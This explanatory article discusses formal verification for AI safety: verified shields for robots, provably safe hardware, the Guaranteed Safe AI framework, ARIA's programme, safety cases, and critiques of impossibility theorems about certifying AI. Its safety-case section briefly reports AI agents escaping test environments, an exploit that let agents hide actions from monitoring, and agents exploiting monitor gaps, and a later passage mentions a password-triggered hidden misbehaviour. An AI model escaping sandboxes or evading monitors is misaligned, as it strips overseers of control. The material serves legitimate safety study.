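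Better search also can't find a short proof where none exists. But it can choose a proof system that allows shorter proofs, as extended resolution does for the pigeonhole principle, or change the program. Bursuc and colleagues let the models rewrite their code to make it easier to prove correct. This is often a good idea in practice because engineers rarely need one particular program. If a safe program has no manageable proof, they can use another that does the same job and has one.

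## Can a proof cover an AI system acting in the world?

Verifiers can't yet prove much about a large neural network, but a network that controls a robot can cause harm only through the robot's actions. Engineers can therefore leave the network unverified and put a small verified program between it and the motors. This program, called a shield, passes on the actions the network proposes. If an action could lead to a violation of the specification, the shield replaces it with a permitted one.

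### A shield for a robot on a grid

A robot moves on a floor of twelve squares. In each step it can go one square up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. A move into a wall leaves it in place. A conveyor belt on B2 and C2 carries the robot one square to the right, whatever it tries to do. The specification is that the robot never enters the stairwell at D2.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
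| 1 | start | | | |
| 2 | | belt → | belt → | stairwell |
| 3 | | | | charger |

It isn't enough to forbid moves into D2. A robot on B2 hasn't violated the specification yet, but it can no longer avoid doing so. An algorithm therefore has to find the squares where the robot can stay safe forever. It starts with the eleven squares other than D2 and removes every square where no action is certain to keep the robot inside the set:

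1. It removes C2, because the belt carries the robot from there to D2.
2. It removes B2, because the belt carries the robot from there to C2.
3. It stops, because on each of the remaining nine squares the robot can stay where it is.

The shield permits every action that keeps the robot on these nine squares. It forbids seven of the 45 combinations of square and action: moving right from A2, down from B1, C1 and D1, and up from B3, C3 and D3. The robot can still reach the charger by going down column A and along row 3.

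"The robot is on one of the nine squares" is therefore an inductive invariant. The proof does not refer to the network, so it is just as valid if the network has a trillion parameters, has been tampered with, or proposes moves at random.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) presents an algorithm that builds shields from specifications in temporal logic. The paper applies them to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The shield is active during training, so the program can propose dangerous actions without carrying them out. In most experiments, the program learned better with a shield than without one.

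The shield's main drawback is that it needs a model of which actions are unsafe in which situations. Suppose the floor at C1 is wet, and a robot that tries to move right from there sometimes slides down to C2. The original proof is still correct for the map, but the real robot can end up in the stairwell. If the designers add the slide to the model, the algorithm also forbids moving right from C1. The robot is safe again but can no longer reach D1.

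A very cautious model can make the robot useless. If any move might take the robot to any neighbouring square, the shield lets it take only one step from A1, to either B1 or A2. Both squares are next to the belt, so the robot has to stand still from then on. This satisfies the specification, which doesn't require the robot to get anywhere. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this problem with shields that also preserve progress towards a goal.

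The shield also depends on an accurate reading of the robot's position. If a sensor reports A1 when the robot is on A2, the shield permits a move to the right, which puts the robot on the belt. State explosion also makes the safe set harder to compute. With five other robots on the same floor, there are 12^6, or about three million, combinations of positions. Researchers are still working on shields that need less computation at run time or adapt to new requirements. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses neural network verification to find the regions where the network may be unsafe and switches the shield on only there. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) deals with specifications with adjustable parameters.

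### Machines that run only proved programs

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to extend this kind of control to all the equipment through which a powerful AI could cause harm. Their main building block is proof-carrying code. They add hardware that runs only such code, and "provable contracts", which are secure devices that check a formal rule before allowing a physical action. Further rules govern how people may change these contracts.

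Tegmark and Omohundro's plan has three steps. First, AI systems discover useful algorithms and knowledge. Second, the same or other AI systems rewrite these as ordinary programs with proofs. Third, a global industry standard requires powerful hardware to run only programs that come with a proof of compliance. They expect the deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, because the insides of a language model are too messy to verify. People would still write the specifications, with help from AI.

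They illustrate the plan with a terrorist group that uses AI to design and spread a virus. The design program would not output anything without a proof that it is safe for humans, the DNA synthesis machine would not make the virus, and the drones would not fly. Each barrier would work even if the AI were far more intelligent than its makers, since no intelligence can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible.

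That last claim is true of the system as modelled. CompCert's proof was correct for a processor that accepted larger numbers than the real one, and a clever attacker would look for such differences. Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a system has no safety proof, malicious AIs will very likely find a way to exploit it. The lack of a proof doesn't imply this, because whatever axioms are used, some safe systems can't be proved safe. But engineers who try and fail to prove a system safe often find a real flaw, as the seL4 team did many times.

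### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of approaches, which includes Tegmark and Omohundro's. A guaranteed safe AI system, in their definition, has a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
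- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces evidence that anyone can check that the system meets the specification in the world model. This can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

For each component they rank the options by how much safety an option would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
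|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | a trained black-box simulator | the intuitions of human judges | improvised tests |
| 2 | a learned generator of causal models, tested against models by scientists | ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | a standard set of tests |
| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | hand-written, for limited properties | tests with randomised details |
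| 4 | models proved to follow from physical laws | logic, with neural networks defining some concepts | automated search for failures from outside |
| 5 | none, because the specification covers all possible worlds | written by AI in parts that people have audited | the same search, using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | hand-written, for comprehensive properties | random search that would eventually cover every input |
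| 7 | | everything people might want in every context | levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | a proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

By these descriptions, the shielded robot has a level 3 specification and a level 10 verifier. Its map is at about level 3 if experts have checked it. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above.

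They argue that testing can't replace proof. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its precautions within a day of release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports good models more than proofs, since bridge builders rely on calculations with generous safety margins and have no formal proof that a bridge will stand.

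The specification becomes harder to write as the system's task becomes more open-ended. "Never give harmful advice" would need a definition of harm and a model of what people do with advice. A simpler measure that usually correlates with harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for that measure. Sometimes it helps to specify the whole system instead of its parts. Nobody can formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian in every photo, but "the car does not hit anyone" is much easier to formalise.

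Dalrymple and colleagues let a world model list several possible behaviours without giving their probabilities, as in the wet-floor example, and suggest doing this for people in particular. A self-driving car's world model wouldn't have to predict what a pedestrian will do, but the verifier would have to check every behaviour the model allows. The car would also monitor whether its assumptions still hold and, if they don't, switch to a simpler backup system with a smaller specification.

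A guarantee can include the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε in each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For a robot that takes one step per second, with ε equal to one in a million, this lower bound is about 92% for a day and practically zero for a year. A wrong model doesn't always cause an accident, so the real risk may be much lower than the bound suggests, but the proof doesn't show that.

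### Safeguarded AI changes course

David Dalrymple, the framework's main author, became the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to identify and reduce the risks of other AI agents. Nine research teams began work on applications in April 2025 (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

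The plan has since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part shortly before applications closed because general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA then dropped the second phase of the physical applications. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan had assumed that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available, which turned out to be wrong.

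Nora Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to build open-source tools that large numbers of AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. ARIA lists 22 projects on the underlying theory. It is also spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

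The new focus has a precedent in an earlier programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which software that included seL4 withstood sustained attacks by security experts, even on a manned helicopter. ARIA's stated reasons for the change concern the speed of AI progress and international politics, so the change doesn't show that the original idea was unworkable. But it does postpone the hardest part, because a proof about a hospital needs a model of patients in addition to the model of computers and attackers needed for a firewall.

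### Is there a good enough model of the world?

Critics of both proposals object that proofs apply to symbols, and that no complete set of symbolic rules exists for physics, chemistry or biology. Formal verification of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 covered only errors in the program, not whether the landing would succeed. Proving that a new virus is harmless might require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers could simulate at most about 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

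Omohundro replies that known physics already accounts for everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers have reliable models of fluids, materials and circuits. This answer is weaker than it seems because engineers can't derive many of their laws from particle physics. They get them from measurements instead, so a proof would have to assume these laws too.

A better reply is to narrow the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and proving that the comparison works is ordinary software verification. The proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

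Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. However, a guarantee requires a more complete model than an attack does, because the model must account for every dangerous plan, while an attacker only has to find one that works.

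Even for software, it is hard to specify that a program does no harm elsewhere. A series of ordinary requests could trigger an unknown bug in a remote database. A proof that rules this out would need a model of that database, including the bug.

### Can anyone measure the starting conditions?

Even with perfect laws of physics, predicting what will happen requires data about the current state of the world. Critics cite a recent map of about a millionth of a human brain to show how hard such data is to collect. The map took years to make and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

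Dalrymple and colleagues accept the point in a footnote. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that do not follow from physics alone. They propose inferring such facts from data and making conservative assumptions about the rest.

In the grid, the designers don't need to know whether the floor at C1 is wet if they forbid every action that would be dangerous on a wet floor. But if too much is unknown, for example if any move might go in any direction, no useful action remains. Safe ranges of speed and distance may be enough for a warehouse robot, but it is much less clear what a chatbot could still say under conservative assumptions about a human brain.

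### Why are there so few precedents?

No drone comes with a proof that it can't hurt anyone, though such a proof would be worth a great deal of money. Critics take this as evidence that such proofs are impractical, and note that self-driving cars lack them too, despite enormous investment. Engineers do use formal methods for these cars, but their proofs are about approximate models of traffic.

Omohundro agrees that the lack of precedents is some evidence of difficulty. He expects it to matter less in future because AI is making proofs easier to produce and more capable attackers are making proofs more necessary. He also argues that the halting problem is not an obstacle, because engineers can design their systems to be verifiable and don't have to verify arbitrary programs.

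This fully answers the objection from the halting problem. The robot's designers chose a shield that needs only a list of squares and permitted actions. But engineers can't redesign pedestrians, weather or viruses. They can only limit the system's contact with them, for example by putting a robot behind a fence. Critics see the greater difficulty in building accurate models of biology or society, where AI has made less visible progress than in finding proofs.

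### Does the proof describe this machine?

A buyer with a valid proof about a DNA synthesis machine still has to know that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof, with the same circuits and no hidden changes. Users of an online chatbot can't inspect the computer that answers them. Critics conclude that such guarantees would require continual physical inspections, which AI companies might refuse and which could create security risks.

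Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that enforces the rules itself. Dalrymple and colleagues describe sensors that detect tampering and erase their secret keys, so that a modified device could no longer identify itself as genuine. This would reduce the number of inspections, but someone would still have to check that the factory built the device correctly. Ammann treats the question as open. She writes that people who didn't produce a proof need good reason to trust that it applies to the system in question, and that existing methods from cryptography and supply-chain security need further work.

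Protected hardware also can't control an AI that acquires unprotected hardware. Omohundro considers this a potentially huge problem and expects the greatest risk during the transition to running all AI systems on proved infrastructure.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers adopt this practice, which is common in aviation and nuclear power. A proof can be part of a safety case, but it doesn't have to carry the whole argument. For the robot, the argument could look like this:

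| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The shield keeps the robot on the nine safe squares of the map. | proof |
| The map matches the floor. | inspection |
| The sensor reports the right square. | tests |
| The robot runs the shield that the engineers verified. | cryptographic signature |

If any of these claims is false, the robot may fall down the stairs, so the whole argument is less certain than the proof. Its advantage is that readers can see which claims rest on tests or inspections.

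In September 2026 OpenAI set out how it would make a safety case for training a new frontier model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the resulting process. A model needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. The company relies on several layers of protection, including sandboxes (closed environments with restricted permissions), monitoring of what models think and do, and tests of whether they behave as intended. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

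Failed attempts to break out are good evidence that a system is isolated, but they don't prove it, because the attackers may have missed a route. In 2026 AI agents got out of several test environments that their developers had believed to be isolated. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes one of these escapes to a configuration error. A proof of isolation would therefore have to model the network as it is actually set up.

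The argument for several layers depends on how independent they are. If a sandbox and a monitor each fail once in a hundred attempts, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. A single flaw that disables both could make joint failure far more likely. A capable agent might also look for a moment when the monitor isn't working. In a 2026 pilot review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found an exploit in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

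The blogger thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI's September proposal would be a great improvement if fully carried out, though perhaps still not enough. Specialists in safety engineering have also criticised how AI developers use safety cases, for example in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A proof checker can reject an invalid proof automatically, but people have to judge whether a safety case is convincing. At OpenAI, the company's own reviewers and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board make that judgement.

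## Do the impossibility theorems rule out certified AI?

Since 2021, several papers have argued that theorems about computation make it impossible to certify a sufficiently powerful AI system. If they are right, proofs can only cover systems too simple to matter. Most of these arguments start from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

### Rice's theorem

Some properties of a program depend only on which inputs it answers and what its answers are. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has that property.

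To prove this, suppose that a program that never answers lacks the property. (If it has the property, we can use the opposite property instead, since deciding one decides the other.) Choose a program q that has it. For any program x and input w, we can write a new program that does the following on every input:

1. Run x on w and ignore the result.
2. If x halts, do whatever q does.

If x halts on w, the new program gives the same answers as q, so it has the property. If x runs forever, the new program never answers, so it lacks the property. An algorithm that decided the property would therefore decide the halting problem.

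Properties of a program's text can still be decidable. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of whether a machine has at most 100 states. A checker can also determine whether a token controller's text contains an instruction that sends a token. If it contains none, the controller never creates a second token. So a decidable property of the text can guarantee an undecidable property of the behaviour, although many safe programs will fail such a test.

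For some properties, a machine can also confirm one of the two answers. The Alignment Forum's explainer *Rice's theorem* describes how to confirm that a program answers at least one input, by running it on all inputs in parallel and waiting. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, a preprint, works this out for a gatekeeper that has to approve programs written by an AI assistant:

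| Requirement | Can a machine confirm every violation? | Can a machine confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| The program never performs a forbidden action. | yes | no |
| Its public output is the same for two different secrets. | no | no |
| It eventually answers every request. | no | no |

Running a program for long enough will reveal any forbidden action it takes, but may not reveal a leaked secret. If one of the two outputs stops earlier than the other, we can't tell whether the program is just slow.

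### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this kind of argument to an AI far more intelligent than any human. It considers an algorithm, Harm(R, D), that decides whether running program R on input D would harm people. A controller with this algorithm could run R only when the answer is no.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" argues that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people. It supposes that such an algorithm, Harm, exists and defines a program called HaltHarm, which takes a Turing machine and an input, runs the machine on that input, and then carries out an instruction that harms people. HaltHarm does harm exactly when the machine halts, so Harm would decide the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The paper then assumes that a superintelligence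 must be able to simulate every Turing machine and that its language contains a harmful instruction, and concludes that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

The following month, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which accepts the theorem but points out that engineers want to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER also rejects the assumption about superintelligence, since engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. It concedes that complex programs may still be hard to predict in practice.

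The distinction between arbitrary and particular programs is correct but not enough. An assistant that runs any code its users submit is one particular program, and it can receive infinitely many different submissions. If submitted code can use the harmful instruction, no algorithm can decide for every submission whether it will do harm.

The better reply to the impossibility theorems is to restrict the system's access to harmful actions. The shielded robot stays on its nine safe squares even if its moves come from a program that simulates Turing machines, and no algorithm can always predict what such a program will propose. If no proposal arrives in time, the shield can make the robot stand still.

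Alfonseca and colleagues define containment more strictly. The controller must stop the AI when there is reason to predict harm and otherwise let it act. A controller that sometimes blocks harmless actions doesn't meet this definition, even if it keeps everyone safe.

They also dismiss formal verification because it works only for restricted classes of programs, while a superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language, one that can express any algorithm. But the seL4 kernel, which has been formally verified, is written mostly in C, a general-purpose language. A language's power determines which programs people can write in it, not how hard it is to verify a particular program. Their claim that any practical method must accept a small error rate doesn't follow either. A sound proof checker makes no false approvals, because it rejects every program without a valid proof.

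Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to show how hard containment would be. When they wrote, about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since settled them all with a Coq proof that goes through 181,385,789 machines. The halting problem is still undecidable, but Alfonseca and colleagues note that undecidability doesn't prevent an answer for a given number of states. It means that the algorithms must become increasingly complex as the number grows.

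### Machines that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) agree that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, meaning that a given judge function approves its output for every input. They propose building AI from a finite set of components already proved aligned, using only operations that preserve alignment. This gives infinitely many systems, each aligned by construction. They also want every system to reach a final state after finitely many steps.

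Their earlier preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), explains how this might work. An ordinary neural network always finishes its computation, so we could apply the judge function to its output for every possible input. As with ACAS Xu, this makes the question decidable but is impractical.

An output filter is an easier option. If the judge function rejects an output, the system returns a default answer that the function accepts. Every output is then acceptable by construction, though the default answers may not be useful. Melo and colleagues consider defining the judge function the main practical difficulty.

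Agents pose a further problem. A program that calls a language model in a loop may run forever, and the filter checks only one output at a time. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state. Their example of a tractable limit is 2^80, but a computer taking a billion steps per second would need about 38 million years to reach it.

A counter also doesn't guarantee that a series of acceptable outputs is safe. A filter that only blocked moves into the stairwell would still let the robot step onto the conveyor belt, so the judge function has to check an inductive invariant.

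The title of the 2025 paper is also too strong. Melo and colleagues write that once halting is decidable, so are other properties, including alignment. This is true if there are finitely many inputs, but not in general. Suppose a program takes a number n as input, behaves like Apt and Kozen's system n, and stops after n steps. It always halts, but it is safe on all inputs exactly when the Turing machine it simulates runs forever.

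### Safety in every finite configuration

In a 2026 preprint, Gumbau Mezquita raises a different objection to Melo and colleagues. He agrees that exhaustive search can settle any single finite configuration, but argues that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) needs a guarantee for every configuration it may turn into. He equates such a guarantee with truth in all finite structures, which no algorithm can decide, by Trakhtenbrot's theorem. If the verifier works over an infinite domain instead, he argues, Rice's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem rule it out. He concludes that appealing to finiteness does not avoid the impossibility results.

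Trakhtenbrot's theorem is about an algorithm that has to give the right answer for every sentence. Developers have one system and one specification, and they may be able to prove that the system meets its specification at every size. For example, checking at most four processes is enough to prove that a step preserves the token guarantee in a network of any size.

Gumbau Mezquita also claims that verifying a family of systems for every size amounts to verifying all finite structures, but this isn't true of every family. For one-way rings whose token carries no value, checking rings of at most five processes is enough to verify many common specifications for rings of every size.

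His formal theorem has a related problem. It states that, for a fixed system and specification, it is undecidable whether the specification holds in all configurations. But a single yes-or-no question is never undecidable, so the systems or the specifications have to vary for the claim to make sense.

The argument from Gödel's theorem has the same gap. Gumbau Mezquita reasons that any framework for describing an AGI must include arithmetic, so some true safety claims can't be proved in it. Incompleteness means that some true statements are unprovable, but it doesn't show that the one we need is among them. Isabelle's logic also includes arithmetic, and the seL4 team still found their proof.

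Gumbau Mezquita would probably reply that a self-modifying AI may turn into anything, rather than staying within a family like the token rings. If it could literally reach every configuration, it would be unsafe, because some configurations are unsafe, such as a network with two tokens. If it can't reach some configurations, something about its rules prevents it, and a proof can use that as an invariant. Proof-carrying code provides one such invariant, and his theorem on whether safety survives a rewrite doesn't prevent designers from building it into their system.

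Self-modification also doesn't make a finite computer infinite. A system with m bits of memory stores its program in those bits, so rewriting the program only moves the system from one of its 2^m configurations to another. An unbounded family of systems arises only if the system can add hardware, and then the proof has to cover that growth, as the token proof does for additional processes.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first. To audit an AGI fully, the supervisor would have to be an AGI itself, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. The argument assumes that a supervisor must be able to understand everything the supervised system might do. The robot's shield only needs a list of squares and permitted moves, and a proof checker only needs to follow the rules of its logic, so both can be much simpler than the systems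 they supervise.

### What grows in the PSPACE argument?

Gumbau Mezquita claims that verification is PSPACE-hard even in one fixed environment. He assumes that specifications for a self-improving AI need partial fixed-point logic, which extends first-order logic with rules that repeatedly recompute a relation until it stops changing. He then claims that no sub-exponential method exists for some of these specifications if P ≠ PSPACE.

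Hardness describes how the computing resources a problem needs grow with its input. If the environment and the specification are both fixed, nothing grows. He relies on the theorem that partial fixed-point logic can express exactly the problems in PSPACE over ordered finite structures. In that theorem, the formula is fixed and the structure grows, so it doesn't apply to a fixed environment. If we instead fix the environment and let the specification grow, verification is PSPACE-hard even for first-order logic, but only because the specifications keep getting longer.

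His chess example has the same problem. He calls the ordinary 8 × 8 board intractable and cites a result about how difficulty grows with the size of an N × N board. But the ordinary board has a fixed size, and solving it is out of reach because it has about 10^44 positions.

A better argument for a similar conclusion is that reachability is PSPACE-complete for systems described compactly, as circuits or programs. Verifying one finite system can therefore take a lot of computation in the worst case, whatever logic the specification uses.

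P ≠ PSPACE rules out polynomial-time algorithms for the hardest problems in PSPACE, but it doesn't imply that these problems take exponential time. They might be solvable in about n^(log n) steps, with the logarithm to base 2. For n = 1,024 this is 2^100, which is far too many in practice but far fewer than 2^1,024. Gumbau Mezquita would need a stronger assumption to rule out all sub-exponential algorithms.

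He uses these results to derive a trilemma in which no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once, where tractable means that it runs in polynomial time. This holds for a verifier that has to handle every system and every specification, assuming P ≠ PSPACE if all the systems are finite, but it fails for some narrower classes of systems. German and Sistla's algorithm for identical processes that communicate in pairs has all three properties, and its results cover any number of processes.

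### Verifiers that may only ask questions

Another preprint, *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), derives the same trilemma from two barriers. The semantic barrier is that verification is NP-hard for ReLU networks and, by Rice's theorem, undecidable for Turing-complete AI systems. Agarwal concedes that deployed language models are not Turing-complete, because they have a fixed context window (the amount of text they can process at once) and limited numerical precision. For these models, only the worst-case computational hardness remains. The concession doesn't cover an agent loop that can store unlimited text.

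The statistical barrier is a limit on evidence, because a fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs. Agarwal argues that for any finite set of inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned system give the same outputs on all of them. The verifier can't tell the two apart, so it has to approve both or reject both. A sound verifier must reject both, including the aligned one, so it is incomplete.

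Her example is a system with one parameter, θ. It takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x > θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A verifier that tests x = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets the same outputs whether θ is 0.04, which is aligned, or 0.06, which isn't.

But Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself. Such a verifier can read θ and compare it with 0.05, a check that is sound, complete and fast. A verifier that may only try inputs needs one test, x = 0.05. If the output is 1, θ is below 0.05 and the system is aligned. If the output is 0, the system is misaligned unless θ is exactly 0.05.

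If Agarwal's statistical barrier applied to verifiers that can read a network's weights, her short argument would also prove that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in mathematics. She claims that the barrier would remain even if P = NP. But if P = NP, a fast algorithm could read a ReLU network's weights and correctly decide whether every input in a given region produces a safe output.

Agarwal also reports an experiment on a small ReLU network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons. Interval bound propagation certified regions covering up to 49% of the intended safe area and was inconclusive for larger ones. She presents this as confirmation of the statistical barrier, but the method calculates with the weights and doesn't test any inputs, so its failure isn't evidence about what tests can show. Each hidden neuron switches on or off along one line in the plane of inputs, and 32 lines divide a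 plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so a complete verifier could settle the claim by solving at most 529 linear problems.

The statistical barrier does apply to anyone who can't look inside a system, such as an evaluator who can only send prompts to a chatbot. If the system misbehaves only when it receives a secret 20-character password, ordinary tests will almost certainly miss the misbehavior, though someone who can read the program may find the password check.

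Gumbau Mezquita relies on the same restriction when he argues that a self-modifying system can evade every practical verifier. His bounded verifiers check only the system's behavior on finitely many inputs, so the system can behave well on those and badly on others. But a verifier that reads a program's text can sometimes determine its output for all inputs without running it, as with a program that always answers 0.

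Agarwal's trilemma is more useful as a description of existing methods:

| Property given up | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Reluplex | The check can take exponential time. |
| Completeness | interval bounds | The verifier sometimes can't prove a true claim. |
| Soundness | approving every system with a high enough test score | The verifier may approve an unsafe system. |

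### Allowing a small error rate

Yao (2025) argues in the preprint *The Alignment Trap* that accepting a small error rate doesn't make certification easier. For any propositional formula with m variables, he constructs a system that causes a catastrophe exactly on the assignments that make the formula false. Verifying that the system is safe then means proving that the formula is a tautology, which is coNP-complete. A single false assignment gives an error rate of 2^−m, so tolerating any error rate below 2^−m leaves the problem just as hard.

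The tolerances that the proof covers shrink quickly as the number of variables, m, grows. For 100 variables, the tolerance must be below about one in 10^30. The proof covers a tolerance of one in a billion only for formulas with at most 29 variables, although Yao claims that it covers realistic tolerances such as this one. Formulas that small have at most 537 million assignments, so a computer can try them all.

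For larger tolerances, random testing works however large the system is. If 4.6 million random tests reveal no failure, we can be 99% confident that the error rate is below one in a million. This bound covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Yao objects that capable AI systems will look for the rare cases in which they can cause harm. This is a good reason to want proofs as well as tests, but it doesn't make the proofs impossible.

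Yao adds that safe systems are extremely rare. With m yes-or-no inputs, there are 2^(2^m) possible yes-or-no functions, and he assumes that only one of them is safe. Most specifications allow more than one. If we choose one of the five actions at random for each of the robot's nine safe squares, about 21% of the resulting policies keep the robot out of the stairwell without a shield. In Yao's own sample of 50,000 random policies, 186 (0.372%) met his safety threshold.

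He also claims that robustly safe ReLU networks have measure zero, so a random choice of weights would almost never produce one. The earlier network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is a counterexample. If we change each of its weights and constants by up to 0.1, y is still at most 1.42 for every x between −1 and 1, so a whole range of weights satisfies the specification y ≤ 1.5.

Rarity would matter little in any case, because developers don't choose programs at random. Programmers write working sorting programs all the time, even though almost no random text is one.

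### What survives

No algorithm can certify every safe program and reject every unsafe one. Longer rules don't remove this limit. Pérez-Acle proves that any sound set of rules n bits long fails to certify some safe program of about the same length. A time limit makes the question decidable, since we can run the program until the limit. But for some programs, any checker that is always right takes about as long as running them.

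These are worst-case results. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstacle comes from programs designed to defeat the checker rather than from typical ones. This is only partly reassuring, because a checker for AI-written code has to handle programs that someone, or the AI itself, designed to get past it.

But a gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program. In Pérez-Acle's proposal, it must admit some programs, must refuse others, and may treat the rest either way. It only needs a list that a machine can check and that contains every program in the first group and none in the second. The operators of a token network could require the gatekeeper to admit controllers that come with a safety proof, and to refuse any that ever create a second token. A safe controller without a proof may then be refused until somebody finds one.

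An arbitrary program may have no safety proof that anyone can find, but engineers can choose an architecture that has one. This is the practical reason to design AI systems for verification from the start, as both CSER and Melo and colleagues recommend.

Agarwal recommends that anyone making a safety claim state which of the three properties they give up, what the guarantee covers and what it leaves out. For example, the developers of the shielded robot would state that the shield may block harmless moves, and that the guarantee covers any program controlling the robot but not errors in the map or the position sensor.
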